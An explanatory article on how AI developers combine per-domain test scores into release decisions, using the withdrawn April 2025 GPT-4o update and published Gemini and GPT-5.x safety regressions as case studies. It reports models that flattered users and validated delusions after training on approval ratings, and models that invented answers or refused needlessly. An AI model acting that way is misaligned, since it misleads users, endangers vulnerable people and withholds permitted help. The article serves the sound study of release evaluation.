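# Per-Domain Release Gates and Aggregate Scores in Deciding Whether an AI Model Ships

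## How many test results become one release decision

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a new or updated model available to users. Before deciding, the developer usually has a long table of test results for the candidate and a matching table for its predecessor, the model that users have now. Some numbers have gone up and others down.

A release decision is difficult when a candidate model is better than its predecessor overall but worse in an important domain. A domain is a kind of task, user or risk that a developer tests and reports separately, such as coding, cybersecurity or conversations with people in a mental-health crisis. Crisis conversations are a high-stakes domain because a single failure can cause serious or irreversible harm. When a candidate does worse than its predecessor on the same test, engineers call the drop a regression. Whether a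 regression in one high-stakes domain stops the release of an otherwise better model depends heavily on the rule for combining test results into one decision, and reasonable-looking rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same results.

### The evidence and the people who decide

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full description of the evidence behind a release decision. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Before any user sees a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to score mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It treats these scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length and form an opinion, a step informally called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations cover misuse by malicious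 users and answers to questions about suicide or health. For the most advanced models, inside and outside testers also try to break the safeguards. After the safety checks, OpenAI runs a live experiment, or A/B test, in which it gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with everyone else's.

A gate is a test whose failure stops a release until the developer changes something, whatever the other results are. A developer can test a domain separately, and even publish the score, without having a gate there. As of May 2025, the OpenAI evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts), but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch.

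Published documents also tend to report results by domain. A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers chemical and biological risks, automated AI research, alignment, cybersecurity and user wellbeing in turn. Someone must still use these separate results to decide whether to release the model.

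For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has an internal Safety Advisory Group review the test reports and recommend a course. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, then makes the go/no-go decision, and can make it without the group. The board may reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers back to that arrangement. It also rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That rule resembles a gate, but OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible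 Scaling Policy. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

Human judgment of this kind is hard to analyse from outside. Explicit rules are easier to analyse, and they show the trade-offs that a person at the top of the process makes implicitly.

### Rules that let gains offset losses

The results below are for a developer's hypothetical model update. Each score is the percentage of test conversations the model handles acceptably, so a score of 96 means it fails in 4% of them.

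| Domain | Share of traffic | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Writing | 30% | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| General questions | 19% | 90 | 91 | +1 |
| Mental-health crises | 1% | 96 | 88 | −8 |

The obvious summary is an aggregate score, one number that combines the results from many domains, usually as a weighted average. With traffic shares as weights, the old model scores 0.50 × 80 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.19 × 90 + 0.01 × 96 = 83.56. The new one scores 88.57, about five points higher. A developer who looks only at this number ships the update, even though the failure rate in crisis conversations has tripled from 4% to 12%. That increase lowers the average by only 0.08 points, which is easy to miss when the total rises by five.

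A rule like this is called compensatory because a gain in one part can make up for a loss in another. The term is common in hiring and examinations, which also combine several scores into one decision. eCampusOntario's *Common Decision-Making Models*, a chapter for human-resources students, describes the compensatory model as one that weights an applicant's scores, so that a strong interview can make up for a weak written test. An A/B test that compares overall user ratings is also compensatory, even if nobody has written down any weights. Each conversation counts once, so ratings from the 99 in 100 that have nothing to do with a crisis can outweigh ratings from the one that does.

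Traffic weights are only part of the problem. If all four domains get equal weight, crisis conversations count 25 times as much, yet the average still rises, from 87.75 to 88.75.

Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, propose a more elaborate compensatory rule for choosing among candidate models in fields such as criminal justice. Experts write a rubric with several dimensions and give each one a weight. The dimensions can be qualities of an answer as well as domains, but the arithmetic is the same. The team first rescales the candidates' quality scores, costs and delays so that the lowest value on each measure becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For each candidate, it then multiplies the quality score on each dimension by that dimension's weight, adds up the products, and subtracts one weighted penalty for cost and another for delay. The team picks the candidate with the highest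 composite score.

When there are only two candidates, as is usual for an update, the rescaling gives one model 1 and the other 0 in every domain, however wide or narrow the gap between them. With the traffic weights, and without cost and delay, the new model in the example beats the old one by 0.99 to 0.01. The margin would be the same if the new model's crisis score had dropped to 40.

### Rules that require every part to pass

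For the release itself, Komarla and Szymanski switch to the opposite kind of rule, a conjunctive one, which requires every part to pass. The average must reach a threshold, and every dimension must also reach its own minimum. Both conditions apply to the scores from an automated judge (a second language model that grades the answers) and to the scores from human reviewers. They require both because, as the example shows, a threshold on the average alone can allow the release of a system that fails on one dimension.

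The per-dimension minimum is an absolute floor, a gate that requires a certain score regardless of the predecessor's score. The update scored 88 on crisis conversations, so it would fail with a floor of 90 but pass with a floor of 85, despite having three times as many failures as its predecessor. Komarla and Szymanski let the team that deploys the system choose any floor, even 0, as long as it records the choice.

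*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for applications built on language models that runs whenever developers merge new code. It tests five dimensions, and its requirements include a safety pass rate of at least 95% and keeping track of context in at least 90% of long research sessions. The thresholds come from experience with the running system. Citation coverage in earlier runs ranged from 88% to 95%, so the paper sets that threshold just below the range to catch breakdowns and ignore ordinary variation. This is a sensible way to find broken software but a weaker way to decide how much harm is tolerable, since a floor based on past performance only reflects what the system could already do. The paper presents 95% on safety as close to zero tolerance, but that threshold allows one failure in twenty. In the example, the old model would have passed a 95% floor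 by one point and the new model would have failed.

A no-regression rule is a gate that requires the new model to be no worse than its predecessor in a given domain, instead of requiring a fixed score. In the example, it blocks the update because 88 is less than 96. Taken literally, it would also block a fall from 96 to 95.9, which could easily be luck. People who use such rules therefore normally add a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss, set in advance, that still counts as "not worse".

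*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) has a rule of this sort. The paper describes a small language model that improves by training on tasks it proposes itself, with a release gate between versions. A candidate must pass four checks, one of which is that accuracy on the test set of every earlier release may not drop by more than five percentage points. The crisis score in the example drops by eight, so the update would fail. A drop from 96 to 91 would pass, though, even though it would more than double the failure rate, from 4% to 9%. The same five-point drop in coding, from 80 to 75, would raise failures by only a quarter. A uniform margin therefore allows the largest proportional increase in failures where the old model was most reliable, and developers have often worked hardest on reliability in high-stakes domains.

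The same gate counts a check that nobody measured as failed, which is useful because under most other rules in this section, a domain without a test can't block a release.

Comparisons with a predecessor also need enough test items. *The Frontier Must Grow* checks for improvement with an exact paired sign test. Both models get the same items, and the tester discards those on which they agree. The tester then calculates how probable the remaining split would be if each model were equally likely to win any one item. To pass, the candidate needs a probability of 5% or less. The same test can check whether a new model is worse, for example on 100 prompts in the crisis domain where the old model fails 4 and the new one fails 12. If the 12 include the original 4, there are eight disagreements, all in the old model's favour, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. If the two sets of failures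 don't overlap, the split is 12 to 4, with a probability of about 3.8%. So 100 prompts are just about enough to establish a tripling of failures, but far too few to establish a rise from 4% to 6%, which most people would also want to know about.

Hiring textbooks distinguish between two ways to apply a conjunctive rule. Under a multiple-cutoff model, every applicant takes every test and must reach the minimum score on each. Under a multiple-hurdle model, applicants take the tests in sequence and are rejected at the first failure. OpenAI's process in 2025 somewhat resembled the multiple-hurdle model, since live A/B tests came only after the safety checks. This order matters in a high-stakes domain because A/B tests expose real people to any problems the earlier tests missed. Under either model, each additional gate increases the chance that a good model is blocked by bad luck.

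### Weighting failures by harm

One compensatory answer is to count harm instead of averaging scores. In 100 million conversations with the example's traffic mix, coding failures fall from 10 million to 6 million, writing failures from 4.5 million to 3.6 million, and failures on general questions from 1.9 million to 1.71 million. Ordinary failures fall by 5.09 million in total, while crisis failures rise by 80,000, from 40,000 to 120,000.

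Suppose one crisis failure does as much harm as $h$ ordinary ones. The update then does more harm than good if 80,000 × $h$ is greater than 5.09 million, or when $h$ is above about 64. To reach the same verdict with a weighted average of the four scores, a developer would have to give crisis conversations about 39% of the weight, even though they make up only 1% of the traffic.

Many people would readily say that a bad reply to a suicidal person is worse than 64 pieces of faulty code, and for them the harm-weighted total blocks the update just as a gate would. But the figure of 64 is uncertain. It depends on what the graders count as a failure. A reply that leaves out a helpline number and a reply that encourages self-harm may both score zero, and some faulty code does real damage. The figure also assumes that models fail as often in real conversations as in the test. Developers often fill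 safety tests with difficult cases, so models may fail less often in real use. If real crisis conversations go wrong only a tenth as often as test conversations, the rise is 8,000 failures and the break-even weight is about 636.

The harm-weighted total also lets coding gains offset additional crisis failures. With $h$ at 100, the update fails. If the new model wrote perfect code and its crisis results stayed the same, ordinary failures would fall by 11.09 million, raising the break-even weight to about 139. The update would then pass, even with the same 80,000 additional crisis failures. A no-regression rule would block it however much coding improved.

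### Several rules under one name

People who dislike averages often ask for a "worst-domain threshold" instead. The phrase sounds precise, and it can mean at least four different things.

One candidate rule is that the worst-domain score, the lowest score a model gets in any domain, must not fall. The old model's lowest score is 80, in coding. The new model's lowest is 88, in coding, writing and crisis conversations alike. The worst-domain score has risen by eight points, so the update passes, even though the score for crisis conversations has fallen from 96 to 88. The rule was meant to catch losses like this, but the minimum doesn't show which domain it came from. Crisis conversations started 16 points above coding, so the improvement in coding hid their decline.

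The other interpretations are the same minimum score for every domain, a minimum score for the high-stakes domain only, and a limit on how far the score in any one domain may drop.

| Possible meaning | New model | Old model on the same floor |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest score must not fall | Passes (80 to 88) | – |
| Every domain must reach 85 | Passes | Fails (coding at 80) |
| Every domain must reach 90 | Fails (three domains at 88) | Fails (coding at 80, writing at 85) |
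| Crisis conversations must reach 90 | Fails (88) | Passes (96) |
| No domain may fall by more than 5 points | Fails (crises down 8) | – |
| No domain may fall by more than 10 points | Passes | – |

The uniform floor of 90 has the strangest result of these, because it blocks the update but leaves users with a predecessor that misses the floor by more in coding and also misses it in writing. A floor of 90 for crisis conversations alone also blocks the update, but the model it keeps in service meets that floor.

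## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, approved on good overall results

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had good overall results but a serious fault in an area that no release test covered. It made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour can put users' mental health at risk.

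OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began moving users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

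### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI picked the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees said that one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

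The offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, also generally looked good. The only negative feedback came from the hands-on "vibe checks", where some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No deployment test measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good ones. OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with positive test results because of subjective flags alone. It launched the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

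The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test finding. The difference matters because vague unease is hard to act on, but a team can build a rough test for flattery in days.

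Sycophancy was also a known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and the company was researching emotional reliance. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI's release process did not include one.

### How user approval changed the training

The update's sycophancy came partly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. OpenAI uses a weighted combination of scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's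 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but made-up numbers can show the mechanism. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, the rewards are:

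- candid: $0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$
- flattering: $0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once $w$, the weight on approval, is above about 29%. The candid answer leads by 0.74 to 0.645 when $w$ is 15%, but the flattering one leads by 0.69 to 0.68 when $w$ is 30%.

The example also shows that changes can do damage in combination even when each looks harmless alone. OpenAI tests many small training adjustments independently and then combines them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. If two changes each moved 15% of the weight from the primary signal to approval, both would pass alone but the combination would fail. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but did not test for the behaviour that the combination had made worse.

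### Why average approval could not reveal the harm

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to earn those ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether its answers have become better or just more flattering. OpenAI's first short statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

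Giving vulnerable users more weight in the average would not have fixed this. In the earlier hypothetical, the crisis score did fall, but here the approval score could rise as the answers got worse, since someone whose delusion the chatbot confirms may well press thumbs-up.

Daily return visits have a similar weakness. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, because distressed people may use a chatbot more, but a rise in daily use is still weak evidence of a better product.

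Even if every harmed user had complained, the average rating would barely have changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rough estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an A/B test gives each model to 100,000 users, who each rate it once, and about half approve. Around 150 people in each group would show signs of suicidal intent. If all of those with the old model approved of it and all of those with the new model disapproved, approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 0.22 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance. Yet 0.15% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time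 is 750,000 people.

Counting bad responses directly helps only somewhat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports such counts from A/B tests but warns that they have wide error bars because the tests are small and the responses extremely rare.

No one knows how many people the April update hurt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They do not attribute these cases to the update in particular, and it was in general use for only a few days.

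### The version that OpenAI went back to

The rollback did not get rid of sycophancy. The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This was another compensatory decision, made this time when the company knew about the fault.

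GG, the predecessor of HH, also shows a limit of no-regression rules, because it was already too sycophantic. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy in April and required HH to be no worse than GG, the rule would probably still have blocked HH, but it would have let through any update that was exactly as bad as GG. An absolute floor could have caught both.

### New grounds for blocking a launch

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

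- Its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns. The company committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the deployment process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some models would go through an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users try them before launch and give feedback.
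- OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

The first of these is the most important, since it addresses the situation in which OpenAI made its mistake, but it is vague. OpenAI did not specify how strong a qualitative signal has to be, or who can block a launch when the product team disagrees. A reviewer could formally consider a personality problem and still approve the model.

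### The tests that followed

Three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Besides running an offline test, OpenAI checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less often than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so good results on a similar score warrant some of the caution that the thumbs-up ratings warranted in April.

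The same card has results for deception, one of the four new blocking concerns. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, GPT-5's reasoning model was deceptive 17% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI was still developing tests for emotional dependency, which it described as important but hard to measure, partly because it is rare.

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Emotional reliance means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and the mental-health emergencies include signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on the two new tests for an October 3 update and, retrospectively, for the August version it replaced.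 The tests also appear in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and in a harder form in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Published | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5, main chat model | Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.052, against 0.145 for GPT-4o |
| October 27, 2025 | GPT-5, October 3 version | Mental-health emergencies | 92.6% acceptable, against 27.3% for the August version |
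| October 27, 2025 | GPT-5, October 3 version | Emotional reliance | 97.6% acceptable, against 50.7% for the August version |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Mental-health emergencies | 99.5% acceptable |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Emotional reliance | 93.8% acceptable |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mental health, simulated users | 99.1% acceptable |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Emotional reliance, simulated users | 95.3% acceptable |
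| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Self-harm, simulated users | 85.6% acceptable |

OpenAI had not yet built its mental-health test when the August version of GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model. That version would have failed nearly three-quarters of the test. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use was far lower. But it built its self-harm tests the same way, and the August version scored 87.4% and 80.5% on those. OpenAI had probably made more progress on self-harm partly because it was already measuring it.

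The new scores are less precise than they look, because clinicians who judged responses in these areas agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. The tests also change. The August model's score for emotional reliance was 50.7% in October and 68.8% in the GPT-5.1 document 16 days later. A no-regression rule is therefore meaningful only if the developer runs both models on the same version of the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.1 Instant and released it even though it scored slightly below its predecessor on both new tests.

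By July 2026, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. These tests grade every reply in a conversation, while the standard tests grade only the last, so they can catch a model that gradually goes along with a delusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports better results for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

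Sycophancy has become harder for people outside OpenAI to track. The documents for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 have no section on it, although OpenAI may well still test for it.

### Warnings that nobody has turned into a test

OpenAI now also looks for faults it has no specific test for. Its method, called deployment simulation, takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the candidate, and searches the results for new kinds of failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this method to forecast that unacceptable mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, a difference that a small A/B test would be unlikely to detect. A search for new types of misaligned behaviour found none.

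The simulation might well have caught the April problem, which users noticed within days in ordinary conversations. But it regenerates only the final reply, so it can't show how weeks of validation would affect someone. The person or model reviewing the replies must also recognise flattery as a fault, which the users in the A/B test mostly did not.

The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the human testers' vibe checks. But OpenAI's decision had some merit, because experienced testers probably find something odd in many updates, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever one of them was uneasy would release very little. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the testers' warning deserved.

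OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to measure what had made testers uneasy. Staff could have taken 200 ordinary requests for advice and had graders compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose the graders saw a difference in flattery on 40 requests and found the new model more flattering on 30 of them. Under a sign test, the probability of getting 30 or more by chance would be about 1 in 900. Testers would need the authority to impose such a delay even when the people responsible for usage figures want to launch.

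OpenAI says that after a security incident in 2026, it introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model before the company's staff get broad access to it. But these tests are prepared in advance, and they give no extra power to a tester who notices something they don't cover.

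## Models released with published safety regressions

OpenAI had no score for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025. In the same month, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model. Google, by contrast, had scores showing that its model broke the company's content rules more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google published the figures and went ahead with a general release.

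### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives results from automated tests that count policy violations in the model's responses to written prompts (text-to-text) and to images (image-to-text). Google's policies forbid child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The preview version's violation rate was 4.1 points higher than its predecessor's on text and 9.6 points higher on images. By late June, when the model was generally available, the gaps had grown to 8.7 and 12.9 points.

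Google describes these changes as "absolute", so they are percentage points. It did not publish the violation rates, which makes the figures hard to interpret. If Gemini 2.0 Flash's violation rate on text prompts was 2%, a rise of 8.7 points would make it more than five times as high, whereas from 30% the same rise would be an increase of less than a third. Each score also combines mild and serious violations across all the policies.

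Google attributed the result partly to training Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely and to answer prompts that earlier models had wrongly refused. The model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the automated grader had flagged, or "not egregious". Those judged not egregious came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

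A separate set of tests supports Google's decision. Evaluators outside the development team used prompts that the developers had not seen, and found content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Google gave no figures for these tests and no examples from the manual review. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, by Shapiro, quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who said that independent analysts could not tell whether there was a problem without such detail.

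### Later Gemini models

Google kept the same format for later models. A typical card has a table with one row per test, showing changes from the previous model, with improvements in green and regressions in red. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and the 2026 cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, each model's baseline is the one before it. In the table below, a plus sign always marks a regression, meaning more violations or more needless refusals.

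| Model | Text | Other languages | Images | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

The largest and most recent regression came in September 2026, when Gemini 3.8 Flash had a violation rate across languages 5.4 points above its predecessor's. This cancelled nearly all of the gain that Gemini 3.6 Flash had made in July. Google called the regression slight, and the only reason it gave for accepting it was that manual review had found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The same sentence appears word for word in all five cards. Google did not name the languages, although a large increase in one or two of them would be a different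 problem from a small increase in all of them.

Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost 3.31 points on tone, which Google accepted because the loss "does not impact the overall safety of the model". That argument is reasonable when the problem is a slightly preachy tone in refusals.

Needless refusals rose in four consecutive Google releases, by about three points in total, though Google described them as low each time. The total is approximate because Google keeps revising its tests. A no-regression rule with a two-point margin would have passed all four releases, because it compares each model only with its immediate predecessor.

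### GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3

OpenAI publishes the scores themselves, so readers can work out how much failures grew. The table shows some of the regressions in its documents for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). "Instant" models answer immediately, while "Thinking" models reason before answering. The failure rates come from deliberately hard prompts, so they are much higher than in ordinary use.

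| New model | Test | Failures, old → new | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Harassment | 18.5% → 25.3% | "Light" regression, improvements under way |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Self-harm prompts with images | 2.4% → 6.4% | Improvements under way |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental-health emergencies | 5.6% → 11.7% | "Slight" regression, with a slight, uncertain improvement in live tests |
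| GPT-5.2 Instant | Harassment | 16.4% → 23.0% | None specific |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate | 10.3% → 19.8% | None specific |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Known jailbreaks | 2.4% → 12.2% | Partly grader errors, the rest to be investigated |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content | 7.4% → 13.4% | Extra safeguards in ChatGPT |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | 7.7% → 10.5% | No increase seen in live tests |

GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment and from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate. OpenAI published both results but discussed neither. It wrote that the GPT-5.2 models generally performed "on par with or better than" their predecessors. For the Instant model, five of the eleven categories improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. "On par" fairly describes the unweighted average, which fell from 92.2% to 91.6%, but not the hate result, where failures nearly doubled.

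OpenAI stated that, on average, GPT-5.3 Instant scored above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed content. That ranking depends on which tests are averaged. Across the eight standard categories in the card, a plain average gives GPT-5.1 90.9%, GPT-5.2 91.6% and GPT-5.3 90.5%, which puts the new model last. Including the three tests with simulated users gives 89.9%, 92.7% and 92.1%, which matches OpenAI's ranking.

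The same card has an even clearer example of a small drop in an average masking a much larger drop in one domain. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI grades against rubrics. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 95.3% on the Consensus version, half a point below its predecessor, but its emergency triage score fell 10.1 points, especially in judging when to ask for more information before referring someone. OpenAI listed this as one of the model's main weaknesses but gave no reason for accepting it.

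### Noise and grading errors

Small changes in test scores are often due to chance, and the GPT-5.2 document gives a rough idea of how much scores move. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 and again in December, using the latest version of the model each time. Its score rose from 90.1% to 93.5% on sexual content involving minors and from 89.5% to 92.7% on other sexual content. Chance or an unannounced update could explain either increase. A three-point drop in one of these tables is therefore weak evidence that a model got worse.

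The drop in the hate score is harder to dismiss because OpenAI found a similar one when it tested GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant again for the March 2026 card. In that test, which labelled the hate category differently, the score fell from 95.9% to 85.1%. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 86.8%, slightly better than GPT-5.2 but with more than three times the failure rate of GPT-5.1. Once GPT-5.2 had shipped, its lower score became the baseline. The March table has no row for harassment, so it doesn't show whether that loss persisted too.

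OpenAI defended two other drops in GPT-5.3 Instant's scores by saying they had low statistical significance. One was in graphic violence, where the score fell from 85.2% to 78.1%. Readers can't check this defence because OpenAI published neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval. If it ran fewer than about 225 prompts on each model, a seven-point drop could fall short of the usual standard for significance. The sensible response would then be to run more prompts, because an inconclusive test is not evidence that the model is unchanged.

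An automated grader also makes mistakes about the old model, so false positives explain a regression only if they have become more common. To show that, Google would have to publish error rates for both models, and it has published neither. Its usual explanation also combines false positives, which are mistakes in the test, with violations that are "not egregious", which are real but which Google considers tolerable. The regression would nearly disappear if nine-tenths of the losses were false positives, but if nine-tenths were mild violations, it would be real and the argument would be about how much they matter.

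### Hard test sets

The difficulty of the prompts can't explain a difference between two models tested on the same ones, though developers often point out that they chose difficult prompts on purpose.

Testing the models on different prompts could explain a difference in scores, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's jailbreak comparison used the same prompts throughout. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI said it had removed the prompts that all its models consistently handled safely, which makes the test harder. Yet the scores it gave for two older Instant models are identical to those in the GPT-5.1 document. Either OpenAI had already used the harder set in November, or it compared the new model's score on the harder test with old scores from an easier one. The GPT-5.2 card does not say which.

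A measurement from ordinary traffic is the best evidence that a regression on hard prompts matters little. OpenAI published one for deception, which it had named in May 2025 as a possible reason to block a launch. In one offline test, it asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about charts but removed the images. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the model following instructions more closely. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient and the model could mention that the image was missing.

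However, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in traffic from live tests before release. This strongly supports releasing the model if the aim is to reduce the total number of deceptive answers, but it is less reassuring for a user whose attachment fails to upload. OpenAI published no traffic figures for harassment and hate in GPT-5.2 Instant.

### Fewer needless refusals

A model that refuses everything would pass most content-safety tests, so violations may rise somewhat when a model becomes more useful. To show that this explains a regression, a developer would need to report needless refusals alongside violations and show that the extra violations come from borderline requests. Google did part of this for Gemini 2.5 Flash by reporting the gain in instruction-following and describing the requests that caused problems.

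The later cards weaken the argument. Gemini 3 Flash cut needless refusals by 10.4 points and text violations by 3.1 points, so reducing one does not always increase the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse on both needless refusals and violations across languages, so greater willingness to help with borderline requests does not seem to explain that regression.

### Safeguards outside the model

A chatbot can be safer than the model it runs on because developers can add protections around the model. Google (2026) describes adding safety filters and extra system instructions. OpenAI relied on similar protections when GPT-5.2 Instant began refusing fewer requests for sexualised text. It applied further restrictions for users it knew to be minors, and said its testing suggested that the safeguards for other users helped. OpenAI made a similar argument for GPT-5.3 Instant three months later.

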